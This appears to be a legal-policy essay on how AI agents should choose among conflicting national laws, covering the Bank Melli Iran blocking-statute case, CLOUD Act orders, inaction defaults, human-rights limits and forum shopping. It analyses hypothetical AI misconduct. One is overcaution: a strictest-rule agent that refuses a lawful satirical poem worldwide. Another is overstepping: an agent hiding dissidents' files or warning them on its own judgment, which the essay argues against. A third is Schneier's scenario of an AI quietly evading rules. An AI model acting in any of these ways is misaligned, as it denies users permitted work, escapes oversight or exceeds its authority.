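Bank Melli Iran, which is owned by the Iranian state, had a branch in Hamburg that depended on Telekom Deutschland for phone and internet service. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, restored its sanctions and put the bank on the sanctions list kept by OFAC, an office of the US Treasury. Some of these sanctions are "secondary", meaning that companies outside the United States risk penalties or the loss of the American market if they deal with anyone on the list.

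The EU has opposed such sanctions since 1996, when it adopted Regulation 2271/96, usually called the blocking statute. Article 5 forbids EU companies from complying, "actively or by deliberate omission", with the US laws listed in the regulation's annex. The EU added the restored Iran sanctions to the annex in 2018.

Telekom ended the bank's contracts with immediate effect that November, although the bank had paid its bills, according to the law firm ADVANT Beiten's *On the Interpretation of the EU Blocking Regulation by the ECJ*. A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to continue the service until the ordinary notice periods ran out, and Telekom then ended the contracts again with ordinary notice. The Telekom group made half of its turnover in the United States, and keeping the bank as a customer could put that business at risk, but dropping the bank because of the sanctions would break EU law.

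The Hamburg appeal court asked the EU Court of Justice how to apply the blocking statute. *CJEU Case C-124/20 / Judgment* (2021), an extract from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, contains the Court's three answers. The first is that the statute's prohibition on complying with the American sanctions applies even if no American court or agency has ordered the company to do anything. The second is that a company may end a contract with a listed customer without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests at first sight that it acted to comply with the sanctions, it has to prove that it didn't.

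The third answer is that a national court may annul the termination, which would keep the contract in force, as long as this doesn't affect the company disproportionately. The court has to weigh the EU's interest in protecting its legal order against the probability and size of the company's losses. It can't assume that the company's freedom to do business comes first, because EU law allows broad limits on that freedom in the public interest. The Court of Justice left this weighing to the Hamburg court.

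Strictly speaking, this limit applies only to annulment. A company that escapes annulment because its losses would be too great may still have breached Article 5. The CJEU's German press release, *Urteil in der Rechtssache C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021), describes the limit more broadly, as a restriction on the prohibition itself.

A company can ask the European Commission to authorize it to comply with the US sanctions if refusing would seriously damage its interests or the EU's. The law firm Willkie calls this the only option that respects both laws, and notes that courts should count an application in the company's favor when they assess proportionality. The company must normally keep obeying the blocking statute while it waits for an answer, so it remains exposed to American penalties.

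Later decisions have increased the legal risk for banks in Europe that act on US sanctions listings. Tehran Bureau's *German court rebukes bank over U.S. sanctions compliance* reports a June 2025 ruling in which a Frankfurt appeal court held that a bank owed compensation to a German who had been its customer for more than thirty years. The bank had closed his accounts soon after his name appeared on the US list, and the speed of the closure counted against it. Skadden's *An OFAC Listing Alone Does Not Justify Refusing a Bank Account* (2026) reports that in another case the EU Court of Justice held that a US listing alone doesn't justify refusing someone a basic payment account.

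### An agent's motives are on record

Under the blocking statute, whether a termination is legal depends on the reason for it. A manager who drops a customer may have several reasons and write none of them down, but an agent trained or instructed to obey US sanctions has an obvious one, and its logs will probably contain it. Telekom could argue about its motives, but if a German operator's system prompt told the agent to comply with all US sanctions, the bank's lawyers would hardly need other evidence.

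The same sentence in a prompt can be legal at the Georgia company and illegal at its German subsidiary, because the blocking statute binds companies formed in the EU but generally not American ones. An operator with offices in both places would need different instructions for each, and the agent would need to know which company it was acting for.

Bank Melli also complicates the warning about "AI henchmen". A law-following agent isn't supposed to base its decisions on penalties. But under the court's test, the size of the American penalty is legally relevant to whether the bank gets its contract back. An agent predicting the outcome would have to estimate that penalty, without treating the violation with the smaller penalty as the right one.

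### Orders to disclose data held abroad

Suppose the telephone agent told the 50 people in Germany about the recording and they agreed to it. The Georgia operator stores the recordings with an American cloud company on a server in Frankfurt, and a US prosecutor investigating the operator obtains a warrant for them.

Under the CLOUD Act (2018), US communication and cloud providers served with a valid warrant must produce data they control, wherever they store it. Congress passed the Act while the US Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over emails on a server in Ireland.

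If the GDPR covers the recordings, it may prohibit the disclosure, and an illegal transfer can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 48 allows the recognition or enforcement of a foreign order to disclose personal data only if the order rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance. The order alone doesn't justify the transfer, so the company needs another ground in the GDPR, such as the one for transfers necessary for legal claims. Because these grounds exist, the two laws do not contradict each other in every case, and an agent that checked only Article 48 would find contradictions that a lawyer could resolve.

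The CLOUD Act provides for comity, the respect that one country's courts show to another country's laws and interests. A provider ordered to disclose a customer's data has 14 days to ask a US court to cancel or narrow the order. It must reasonably believe that the customer is not a US person and doesn't live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a qualifying foreign government. A government qualifies only if it has a data-access agreement with the United States and gives providers similar rights. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements. The EU began negotiating one in 2019 but had none in 2025.

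If the conditions are met, the court weighs the following, along with the interests of any foreign authority for which the United States is seeking the data:

- the interests of the United States, including the investigators' interest in the data;
- the foreign government's interest in preventing the disclosure;
- the penalties that the provider would probably face abroad;
- the customer's location, nationality and ties to the United States;
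- the provider's own ties to the United States;
- the importance of the data to the investigation;
- the chance of getting it in time by a less damaging route.

The procedure isn't available in the example, because Germany had no qualifying agreement and the cloud company's customer, the operator in Georgia, is a US person. The 50 people in Germany whose voices are on the recordings don't count as customers. But the Act preserves the older case law on comity, so the provider could still ask the court to consider German interests.

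The leading case is *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987). After a light aircraft crashed in Iowa, the people injured sued its French manufacturers and asked for documents. French law made it a crime to disclose them for foreign litigation except through treaty channels. The US Supreme Court held that American courts didn't have to use the treaty procedure first and should look at the facts of each case. It mentioned five relevant factors: how important the documents are, how specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States, whether there is another way to get it, and how far each country's important interests would suffer. It also noted that a foreign ban doesn't remove an American court's power to order disclosure.

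Four justices thought courts should normally try the treaty procedure first. Justice Blackmun, writing for them, warned that judges are poorly placed to weigh foreign interests and that bias toward their own country would likely affect the result. An agent could have a similar bias. In Wang and Suresh's tests, even Chinese models tended to assume US rules when they had to give a single answer in English.

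### What the agent could do

An agent facing contradictory duties has at least four options.

An agent that does nothing still favors one law over another, and which one depends on what was already happening. If Telekom's agent had done nothing, the bank would have kept its phone lines, as EU law required. If the cloud company's agent does nothing, the recordings stay in Frankfurt, which also favors EU law. In a payment case, inaction favors the sanctions. Mondaq's *High Court finds UK broker did not breach contract* describes a London broker that refused to send a client about $16.5 million after OFAC listed the client. The High Court found no breach of contract.

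Still, inaction can often be corrected later. A company can disclose withheld recordings next month, but it can't take back recordings that a prosecutor has heard. Similarly, while a court considers a provider's request under the CLOUD Act, the provider must preserve the data but normally doesn't have to produce it. An agent could also preserve and withhold data by default, but it would have to suspend routine deletion. Otherwise, in the example, a deletion schedule could destroy the evidence while the agent waited.

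Asking a human is better if the right person is available and the agent explains the problem properly. The law's procedures for such conflicts are to apply to the Commission for authorization or go to court, and only the company can use them. The question should go to the operator's lawyers, because a user has no authority to decide which country's order the company will disobey. The agent also needs a rule for what to do until they reply, because a 14-day deadline still applies even if nobody reads the agent's message.

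If nobody replies, the agent could still decide by following the law with the closest connection. In Bank Melli, the contract, the service and the branch were all in Germany, so the agent would follow EU law. For the recordings, the people and the server are in Germany, but the operator, the cloud company and the investigation are American. The agent would have to weigh the two countries' interests, which Blackmun doubted that judges could do well. It also could not protect the company from the country whose law it rejected.

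The operator could also rank the laws in advance, for instance by telling the agent that EU law prevails over US sanctions for customers in Germany. As when it names a single law, the operator knows its own position best but will be tempted to favour the law that would cost it more to break. The maximum German fine for violating the blocking statute is €500,000, which is trivial compared with half of a telecommunications group's turnover. European companies have tended to follow the US sanctions.

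A combination would work better than any one of these options. The agent would keep things as they are, preserve any data, and send the question and its deadline to the operator's lawyers. An operator's ranking would apply only to duties that lawyers had already found contradictory, because otherwise an operator could use it to avoid a rule that was merely strict.

### The inaction rule and laws that punish omissions

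In its Model Spec, OpenAI instructs models to "default to inaction" when two principles at the root level, the highest level of authority, conflict. The rule to comply with applicable laws is one level lower, so the inaction rule as written doesn't cover two contradictory national laws. The general rule that a later message prevails over an earlier one at the same level doesn't resolve the conflict either, because both duties come from the single instruction to comply with applicable laws. The closest guidance is that a model that can't fulfill an instruction should say so openly, and refuse if it has no way to proceed.

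If a developer extended the inaction rule to laws, it would work for prohibitions and fail for duties to act. Legal systems contain many such duties:

| Duty | Who has it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a personal-data breach to the regulator under the GDPR | The company responsible for the data | 72 hours after discovering it, where feasible |
| Reporting a suspicious transaction in the United States | The bank | Usually 30 days |
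| Reporting apparent child sexual abuse material in the United States | The online service that learns of it | As soon as reasonably possible |
| Helping someone in an emergency in Germany | Anyone who can reasonably do so | Immediately |

These duties bind people and companies, not the agent itself. If the agent stays silent about a data breach, a company that relies on it alone will miss the deadline, though the silence may make no difference if other people and systems are also watching for breaches. The first three duties allow enough time for the agent to stop and tell someone, so for them the inaction rule needs only a small addition requiring the agent to tell someone whenever it stops.

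The last duty allows no such delay. Suppose one of the 50 people in Germany collapses during the call. The GDPR allows the use of personal data to protect someone's life, but an agent that noticed only a rule against sharing health information might think it conflicts with the duty to help, and hang up. Even if the two did conflict, hanging up would be the worst choice. When waiting could cause serious and permanent harm, the agent needs a different default, such as calling for help and reporting it afterwards.

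### Laws that command wrongs

The conflicting laws discussed so far have had defensible purposes, but a government can also order a messaging company to identify the organizers of a peaceful protest, or make it a crime to mock the president. Even when only one country's law is involved and the agent knows exactly which law applies, it may have a good reason not to obey.

There are three main positions on what it should do. An agent could obey every valid law. It could obey only law from legitimate institutions, which is the premise behind the case that Kolt and colleagues make for aligning AI with law. Or it could obey law subject to human-rights limits. They lead to different results:

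| Law | Obey all valid law | Obey law from legitimate institutions | Obey law within human-rights limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dictatorship orders companies to identify protest organizers | Complies | Refuses | Refuses |
| A dictatorship prohibits fraud | Complies | Has no legal reason to comply | Complies |
| A democracy orders mass surveillance of a minority | Complies | Complies | Refuses |
| A democracy bans the display of Nazi memorabilia | Complies | Complies | Depends on how it reads free speech |

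Obeying every valid law is the most predictable position. The agent doesn't need a political theory, and the developer doesn't have to decide which parliaments have authority. Kolt and colleagues recognize that if AI systems choose which laws to follow, the law no longer applies equally to everyone, and the rule of law may eventually suffer.

They still reject unconditional obedience. They think a well-aligned system clearly wouldn't comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They also point out that human societies depend on some people resisting the law, as in civil disobedience, and that legal systems excuse some violations, such as through the defense of necessity.

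Kolt and colleagues, discussing whether human laws suit machines, observe that legislatures usually write laws expecting officials to enforce them only partly. This makes unconditional obedience more dangerous in agents than in people. A government that wants to find every critic needs thousands of officials and informants, some of whom will be slow, lazy or ashamed. Agents that obeyed every order would remove the protection this gives critics, so a repressive law could do more harm than it did when people had to carry it out.

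Obeying a national law may not protect people from later punishment. After German reunification, courts convicted former East German border guards of killing people who had tried to flee, although the guards said East German law had allowed them to shoot. The European Court of Human Rights upheld such convictions in 2001. Similarly, a company whose AI agent identified dissidents under a valid decree couldn't be sure a later court would accept the decree as a defense.

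The second position follows from Kolt and colleagues' argument that law is preferable to rules written by companies because it comes from transparent and accountable processes, at least in democracies under the rule of law. That argument gives an agent little reason to obey the decree of a ruler who answers to nobody.

Judging whole states by their legitimacy is a poor way to decide which laws an agent should follow. People in a dictatorship need protection from fraud and theft as much as anyone, and an agent that ignored all their country's laws would take that protection away. Elected legislatures also pass unjust laws, through a process that may look proper to everyone except the people shut out of it. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a tax that mainly harms a minority with too little political power to change it.

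### Human-rights limits

Under the third position, whether an agent should follow a law depends on how that law affects people, so the agent can refuse the order to identify protesters and still obey the ban on fraud. Kolt and colleagues mention international human-rights law as one possible standard for cases where domestic law violates it.

OpenAI has published a version of this approach in its red-line principles. It commits never to let its models facilitate severe harms, including persecution and mass surveillance. It also rules out using them to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. In its February 2026 post on localization, OpenAI applies these principles to every deployment, including versions it adapts for governments. Under them, a government with a national version of the model couldn't use it to find dissidents, even if its own law required the search.

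The principles are less clear about speech. Reporting a peaceful critic to the police would plausibly count as persecution, but OpenAI accepts that its products may leave out content for legal reasons, as long as they tell the user. A law can therefore make the products withhold content, but it can't make them report critics. The principles also restrict how people use the models but barely cover what the models refuse to do. If a model declined to help with a lawful petition because a government disliked petitions, it would arguably make civic participation harder, even though nobody had used it for that purpose.

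The red lines in OpenAI's Model Spec are promises by the company, and they aren't evidence that the model will recognize a disguised request. They appear in the overview, which OpenAI wrote primarily for human readers, and the direct instructions to the model come later. The promise to tell people about legally required omissions covers only OpenAI's own consumer products. OpenAI encourages other operators to do the same but doesn't require it.

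International law doesn't remove the need for judgment. The main treaty on civil and political rights protects free expression but lets states restrict it by law where necessary, for instance to protect public order or other people's rights. Repressive governments routinely claim their bans meet this test. Democracies also disagree about the limits of free expression. The treaty requires states to prohibit some kinds of incitement to hatred, but the United States ratified it with a reservation on that article to protect free speech. An agent asked to display the items in the Yahoo case could find support in human-rights law for either the French or the American answer.

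### Who may judge a state's laws?

A developer that decides which laws deserve obedience takes a political power that nobody gave it. Voters can't remove its executives, and the people of the country concerned probably have no say. The power could also grow, because a company that may ignore a law against insulting the king might later call a privacy law or a digital tax oppressive too, especially if the law is expensive to follow.

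The usual reply is that obeying every state isn't neutral either. If an agent gives the police a list of protesters, it has helped the government against them, and the developer chose to build an agent that would. A developer that adopts a rule of obedience still makes a political choice, but makes it earlier and for every country at once. The developer can avoid direct participation by leaving the country, but then the protesters lose a useful tool.

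Both arguments are right, so the power should be kept small. Courts' treatment of foreign law is one precedent. They normally apply it without asking whether it is wise, but refuse when it violates their most basic public policy. In *Oppenheimer v. Cattermole* (1976), British judges considered a Nazi decree that had stripped Jewish emigrants of their German citizenship and property. Lord Cross thought it so grave a violation of human rights that an English court ought to refuse to recognize it as law at all. He reached that view without judging the rest of German law. Unlike developers, though, courts have public authority to make such judgments, and they give reasons that can be challenged on appeal.

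A developer could at least imitate that restraint by publishing a short list of things its agents won't do for any government, tying each one to a human-rights rule that most states have accepted, and letting outsiders challenge how it applies the list. It could also limit the agent to refusing. If an agent refuses to identify dissidents, the government can still try to identify them itself. Hiding the dissidents' files or warning them would be a much larger power, because the agent would be acting against a state on its own judgment. This limit fits OpenAI's view that models shouldn't pursue the company's mission autonomously.

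The limit will sometimes prevent a warning that would have saved a life. But the agent will also meet false claims of persecution, perhaps from a fugitive who wants help hiding from an ordinary fraud investigation. If the agent has misunderstood the situation, a refusal does less damage than a warning.

### How one country's speech ban could spread

A strictest-rule agent can carry out repression without receiving any order. Suppose a user in Munich asks the agent to publish a satirical poem about the king of Thailand on a public website. German law allows the poem. Thai law punishes insults to the king with up to 15 years in prison. The agent then does the following:

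1. It lists every country with possible readers, which includes Thailand.
2. It finds the Thai ban in its legal database.
3. It removes publication from the set of permitted acts, because one connected country forbids it.
4. It refuses, and does the same for users in Buffalo, Vienna and everywhere else.

No Thai court has ordered anything, and no Thai official knows about the poem. The agent would impose one country's removal rule on the whole world, which courts declined to do in *Google v CNIL* and the Australian case against X. Courts also don't ordinarily enforce another country's criminal laws, as the agent would.

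Respecting each law's territorial limits won't always prevent this, because some laws are written to apply everywhere. Article 38 of Hong Kong's 2020 national security law covers offenses committed outside the territory by people who aren't permanent residents there. Read literally, it applies to a student in Buffalo who calls for sanctions against Hong Kong's government. China's content rules for AI services apply only to companies that serve the public in China, but a ban like Hong Kong's would reach every agent in the world that follows the strictest rule, whoever built it.

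If agents followed the strictest rule among conflicting national laws, governments could learn to use this. Today a state that wants to silence critics abroad has to find them and pressure them or the platforms they use. With such agents, the state would only have to pass a broad statute, and other countries couldn't restore the right to publish by protecting it.

The narrower test suggested earlier for public posts, which counts only the people whom a post names or targets, needs an exception for officials who are criticized for what they do in office. Without that exception, the law of the king's country would apply to the poem because it names him, and every ruler could veto criticism of himself. The refusals that the Oversight Board recorded in existing models followed a similar pattern.

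The agent could also try to limit the audience, for example by publishing the poem in Germany and blocking it in Thailand. This is roughly what X did for users in Australia. It keeps the poem available to readers elsewhere but still enforces the ban against people in Thailand, and a developer with human-rights limits might refuse even that.

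## Forum shopping and limits on the choice

A government could exploit an agent that follows the strictest rule by passing a broad statute. But companies and users usually have an incentive to get the agent to follow a lenient law. Arranging facts or declarations to reach a more convenient court or law is called forum shopping.

Forum shopping for an agent changes only which law is selected, but it can still be worthwhile because the agent acts on that law immediately, while a court may never hear the case.

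### What each party could gain

An operator saves the cost of obeying a strict rule, a user gets a task done that the agent would otherwise refuse, and a developer may win customers who want fewer refusals. Each design is open to different moves:

| Move | Designs most open to it | Designs that resist it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator names a lenient law | Operator names the law | Developer's home law, user's or affected person's location |
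| The operator incorporates in a lenient place | Any that counts the operator's home | Any that considers only where people are |
| The user gives a false location | User's location | Developer's home law |
| The customer picks a model trained to another country's law | Developer's home law | None completely |
| An agent passes work to an agent configured elsewhere | Any whose settings stay behind | Any whose settings travel with the task |
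| The developer relocates | Developer's home law | User's or affected person's location |

Some designs only partly prevent forum shopping. An agent that follows the strictest rule among the listed countries gains no freedom when an operator adds a lenient country, but it does if the operator or user removes a strict one. If the agent applies the law of the place where the affected person is, the user's claims about their own location don't matter, but the user can still claim that everyone on the contact list is in New York. An agent that works out the applicable law itself can be misled by false facts at any step where it relies on someone's word.

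Someone shopping for a favorable law is most likely to edit a prompt, which is free, or form a company, which costs little. Moving an AI developer is harder because it means moving staff and finding new investors or data centers. A developer that moves also remains subject to laws that depend on where it sells, such as the EU AI Act.

An agent might also forum-shop without being asked. *Superintelligence and Law* quotes a scenario from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, in which an AI system has all the world's financial information and laws and the goal of "maximum profit legally". He expects it to find new ways around the rules, some too complicated for people to notice. One obvious way would be to move each part of a transaction to the most lenient country. An agent that followed the purpose of a law as well as its wording would be less likely to do this, but the paper treats building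 one as an unsolved problem.

### Flags of convenience

Shipowners have been able to choose among countries' laws for about a century. A merchant ship has to register in some country and fly its flag, and on the high seas that country's law governs most of what happens on board. According to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), many leading flag states run open registers, which accept foreign-owned ships, have minimal nationality requirements and offer owners some benefits. Critics call these flags of convenience.

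At the start of 2026, ships registered in Liberia could carry 447 million tons, those in Panama 350 million and those in the Marshall Islands 318 million, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). Together that is about 45% of the world's capacity of 2.5 billion tons, but the biggest owners are in Greece, China and Japan. Greek companies own more capacity than those of any other country, yet only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*.

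These figures show that owners will choose a foreign law on a huge scale when the rules let them, but not that standards fall as a result. The International Chamber of Shipping, a trade association of shipowners, grades flag states on 19 criteria, including inspection records and the treaties each state has ratified. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registers each had at most one negative mark, as did China, Greece and Japan. The largest open registers are evidently not refuges for unsafe ships, although shipowners have an interest in that conclusion and the grades don't cover the taxes that an owner avoids.

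Part of the reason is that countries inspect foreign ships that call at their ports and can detain dangerous ones, whatever flag they fly. A register whose ships keep failing inspections therefore becomes less attractive to owners. The 50 people in Germany in the telephone example have no equivalent protection, because nobody checks an agent's settings before its call connects.

The lower end of the market looks worse. Some small registers have grown quickly, reportedly because of the "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers, often with unclear owners and no insurance, that carry oil in breach of sanctions. UNCTAD reports that the average time between a ship being sanctioned and changing flags halved in 2025. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* describes how pressure on the registers has since driven some of the tankers that carry Russian oil onto Russia's own register.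 Similarly, if the leading AI developers closed off lenient settings, some customers for AI agents could move to a model from a country whose government didn't object.

### Company charters

American companies can choose their law even more easily than shipowners can. A business may incorporate in any state and operate in all the others. Under the "internal affairs doctrine", the law of the state that chartered it still governs relations among the company, its directors and its shareholders. Delaware has dominated the market for incorporations for decades.

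The legal scholar Roberta Romano called the competition among states for corporate charters the "genius of American corporate law". States want the charter fees, so they pay attention to investors and update their laws quickly. Investors who dislike a state's law can pay less for shares in its companies, which gives managers a reason to choose a state with good law. The opposing view is that managers choose the state, so states compete to please managers.

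Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. In March 2025 Delaware changed its law to give controlling shareholders more protection from lawsuits. Romano's supporters could see this change as a prompt response to the market, while her critics could see it as a state lowering its standards to keep companies incorporated there.

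In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) takes the critical view further. He expects that competition between states to sell regulation will favor whichever state restricts least, until hardly any regulation remains. He also argues that the choice of state affects people who did not agree to it, because the chartering state's law helps determine how much the public can learn about a company's owners and whether someone the company has injured can recover money from the owners.

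Whether Romano's argument holds therefore depends on who bears the effects of the chosen law. The argument is strongest for shareholders, who can refuse to invest. It may also apply to an operator and a large business customer who negotiate which law the agent will follow in their dealings. It doesn't apply to someone who answers a phone in Munich, because that person can't lower the price of anything when the operator picks a lenient law.

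### Companies run by software

The market in charters could also let software choose its own legal home. In articles published from 2014 on, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that American statutes already allow software to control a limited liability company (LLC). A founder sets up the company, adopts an internal agreement that requires the company to act as the software decides, and then withdraws. Through the company, the software can own property, make contracts and sue without becoming a legal person itself.

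LoPucki calls the result an algorithmic entity and thinks it would be most competitive at crime, because it has no body to imprison and no fear of punishment. Only one state would need to allow such entities, since a software-run company could form there, do business elsewhere, and move its registration if the state changed its law. Bayern had written that legislatures could easily amend their statutes if they disliked the idea. LoPucki replies that states don't want to lose charter sales, and that founders would buy the company they wanted from another government.

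Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, doubts that the technique works because he thinks courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left. Bayern (2019) answers in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that two companies could own each other, so neither would lack a member. He adds that one-person companies once seemed just as much of a loophole. He argues that if the courts of even one state accepted his reading, other states would almost certainly recognize the companies formed there.

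Bayern also points out that such a company would still face outside regulation, and this matters more for the choice of law than whether his technique works. The internal affairs doctrine doesn't cover phone calls, so a software-run company from the most permissive state in America would still break German law by secretly recording a call with someone in Munich. LoPucki accepts that governments can seize any assets a company keeps on their territory and set conditions for doing business there.

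The company would gain anonymity. LoPucki describes an experiment in which the political scientist J.C. Sharman asked 54 firms in 22 countries to set up a company for him. Seventeen were willing to do it without independent proof of his identity. LoPucki thought the United States was unlikely to require companies to disclose their real owners, and cited an estimate that gave one bill a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

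### Whether AI operators have done this

LoPucki and Bayern make arguments about what the law would allow, but neither documents an AI operator that chose a lenient law for its agents to escape a stricter one. The shipping and charter markets are therefore evidence that operators would be tempted to do this, not that any have. It could still be happening, since an operator's choice would normally be in a private system prompt that outsiders would have little chance of seeing.

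When Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to foreign companies with majority owners in places such as China, it explained that companies from those places had been getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Shipowners use the same method, though these companies were avoiding a developer's sales policy rather than choosing the law an agent follows.

### How the law refuses a choice

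Contract law already limits forum shopping. Rome I keeps mandatory rules in force, whatever law a contract names, when the contract has no real foreign element (Article 3(3)) or when one party is a consumer (Article 6). Both articles apply regardless of why the foreign law was chosen, so a court only has to look at where the relevant facts are located.

In some legal systems, a party's motive does matter. French courts have a doctrine called *fraude à la loi*, or evasion of the law. Its classic case, from 1878, concerned the Princess de Bauffremont, who could not divorce under the French law of the time. She took the nationality of a small German duchy and married again. France's highest civil court refused to let her escape French law, because she had changed nationality for that purpose. China's Supreme People's Court likewise tells judges to disregard foreign law when a party has deliberately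 created a connection to it to avoid China's mandatory rules.

Jurisdictions differ on how freely a business can choose which company law governs it. Under the "real seat" doctrine, which several European countries apply, a business must incorporate where it is administered. California applies parts of its own company law to some companies that are chartered elsewhere but otherwise Californian. But in *Centros* (1999), the EU Court of Justice required Denmark to register a branch of a British company that did no business in Britain, even though its owners had chosen Britain to avoid Denmark's minimum-capital rule. LoPucki thinks the remaining restrictions would barely constrain a software-run company, since rules about shareholder meetings have little effect on a company without real shareholders.

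The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state. But in the *Saiga* case (1999), an international tribunal held that other countries can't refuse to recognize a ship's nationality on the grounds that the link is weak. The requirement has had little practical effect, and the open registers have kept growing.

For an agent, a test of facts is more practical than a test of motive. An agent can often find out that the people it is calling are in Germany, but it is unlikely to learn why its operator incorporated in Georgia. Most companies incorporate there for ordinary reasons.

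### A trained minimum with a choice above it

A design could follow the pattern of Article 6. The developer trains in a minimum that no operator or user can remove, and the operator chooses the law for everything else. Let S be the set of acts that the operator's selected law permits, and M the set of acts that the minimum forbids. The agent may do what is in S but not in M:

P = S \ M

If an operator names a more lenient law, S grows but M stays the same. Under the strictest-rule design, an agent loses options with every new country involved in a task. This design avoids that because involving another country doesn't add its whole legal code to M.

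The minimum limits what an operator gains from a lenient law or a convenient charter. It also limits delegation, if the agent treats asking another agent to do something forbidden the same as doing it. A user who gives a false location does not change the parts of M that are the same everywhere. The design does not stop a customer from picking another developer's model, or from downloading a model's weights and training the minimum out. Only a legal requirement or an agreement among developers would address that, and neither would stop everyone.

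Serious crimes that practically every country punishes, such as murder and theft, are the natural starting point for the minimum. Treaties could extend the list. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, for example, commits more than 75 countries to punishing unauthorized access to computers. An agent whose minimum included a ban on such access should have stayed out of the Australian Medicare portal without having to identify Australian law.

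### Who writes it, and what to do about disputed offenses

Because the developer has to train the minimum into the model, it is the most obvious party to write it, but also the least legitimate. The developer's mistakes would also spread, since *Superintelligence and Law* warns that many agents will probably share a handful of underlying models, and one model's legal values would reach every agent built on it. If the minimum were taken from treaties and published with its sources, the developer would have less to decide, and outsiders could point out any item that didn't belong.

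The list of offenses needs a human-rights test, and someone to apply it, as well as a count of the countries that recognize each offense. UNESCO found in 2022 that at least 160 countries treat defamation as a crime, so a rule that covered any offense recognized by four-fifths of the world's states would include defamation. Agents everywhere might then refuse to help with criticism of powerful people.

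Countries that prohibit the same crime can still define it differently. Helping someone to die is legal under certain conditions in Switzerland and a serious crime in many other places. An agent trained never to assist a killing has to decide whether that rule forbids booking a patient's train to Zurich for an assisted death. The minimum rules that apply whichever law is selected should cover only acts that undisputedly fall under each crime. Whether the agent may book the train would then depend on the selected law or a human's decision.

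German and Georgia law differ on secret recording, so it can't qualify as a crime recognized almost everywhere. If the developer's minimum rules covered only such crimes, the operator could choose Georgia law and secretly record all 50 people in Germany. To protect them, the developer has to add rules on some disputed subjects. Those rules can refer to the affected person's law instead of setting one standard worldwide.

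Rules of this kind should cover only things done to a private person, such as recording them or taking their data. If they also covered what people say about officials, the minimum would bring back the Thai ban on insulting the king.

### What evidence an agent could ask for

Above the minimum, the agent could require a real connection between the task and the law the operator names. Many American courts do something similar with contracts, asking whether the chosen state has a substantial relationship to the deal or the parties had another reasonable basis for choosing it.

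Documents from the operator would be weak evidence. A certificate of incorporation proves that a company filed papers in Georgia, but not that it does anything there. Some papers are also false. Shipping has a growing problem with fraudulent registrations and even fraudulent registers. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) reports that the UN's shipping agency aims to finish non-binding guidelines on ship registration in 2027.

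Facts that the operator needs for the task itself are harder to fake, because a call to a false phone number won't reach the customer and a parcel sent to a false address won't arrive. These facts can mislead too, but an operator can't change them all by editing a line in a prompt.

The agent could also ask for more evidence when the named law is lenient. It can accept without proof an instruction to follow a stricter rule, because a mistake would usually cause only minor inconvenience. Before it follows an instruction that removes someone's protection, it should have either supporting facts from the task or a person at the operator who takes responsibility for the instruction. This would burden honest operators a little, mostly on tasks that cross a border.

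### Georgia law and the 200 calls

Suppose the operator writes "apply Georgia law to all recordings" in the system prompt. The number of announcements depends on the minimum that the developer has trained in:

| Trained minimum | Calls with an announcement |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Serious crimes only | 0 |
| Serious crimes, plus the consent rule where the called person is | 50 |
| Serious crimes, plus an announcement on every recorded call | 200 |

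The third version fits the example best. On a call to Buffalo, New York's rule requires no more than Georgia's, so the agent follows the operator's instruction and records without an announcement. On a call to Munich, the trained rule overrides the instruction, and the agent asks for consent before recording. Reincorporating in another state would make no difference, because the rule doesn't depend on the operator's home. The operator could still choose to have all 200 recordings announced, and Georgia law could govern its contracts with business customers.

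A user might try to get around the rule by telling the agent that all 200 people are in New York. If 50 of them have German phone numbers, the agent would have a reason to doubt this and to announce the recording on those calls anyway.

The fourth version is easier to train and test, because the agent doesn't have to know where anyone is. But its 150 unnecessary announcements give the operator a reason to switch to a model without the rule. The third version gives it less reason, but some operators would still prefer an agent that never announces anything. Protection for the people those operators call depends on whether other developers train their models to follow the same rule, or whether German authorities pursue the companies that switch.
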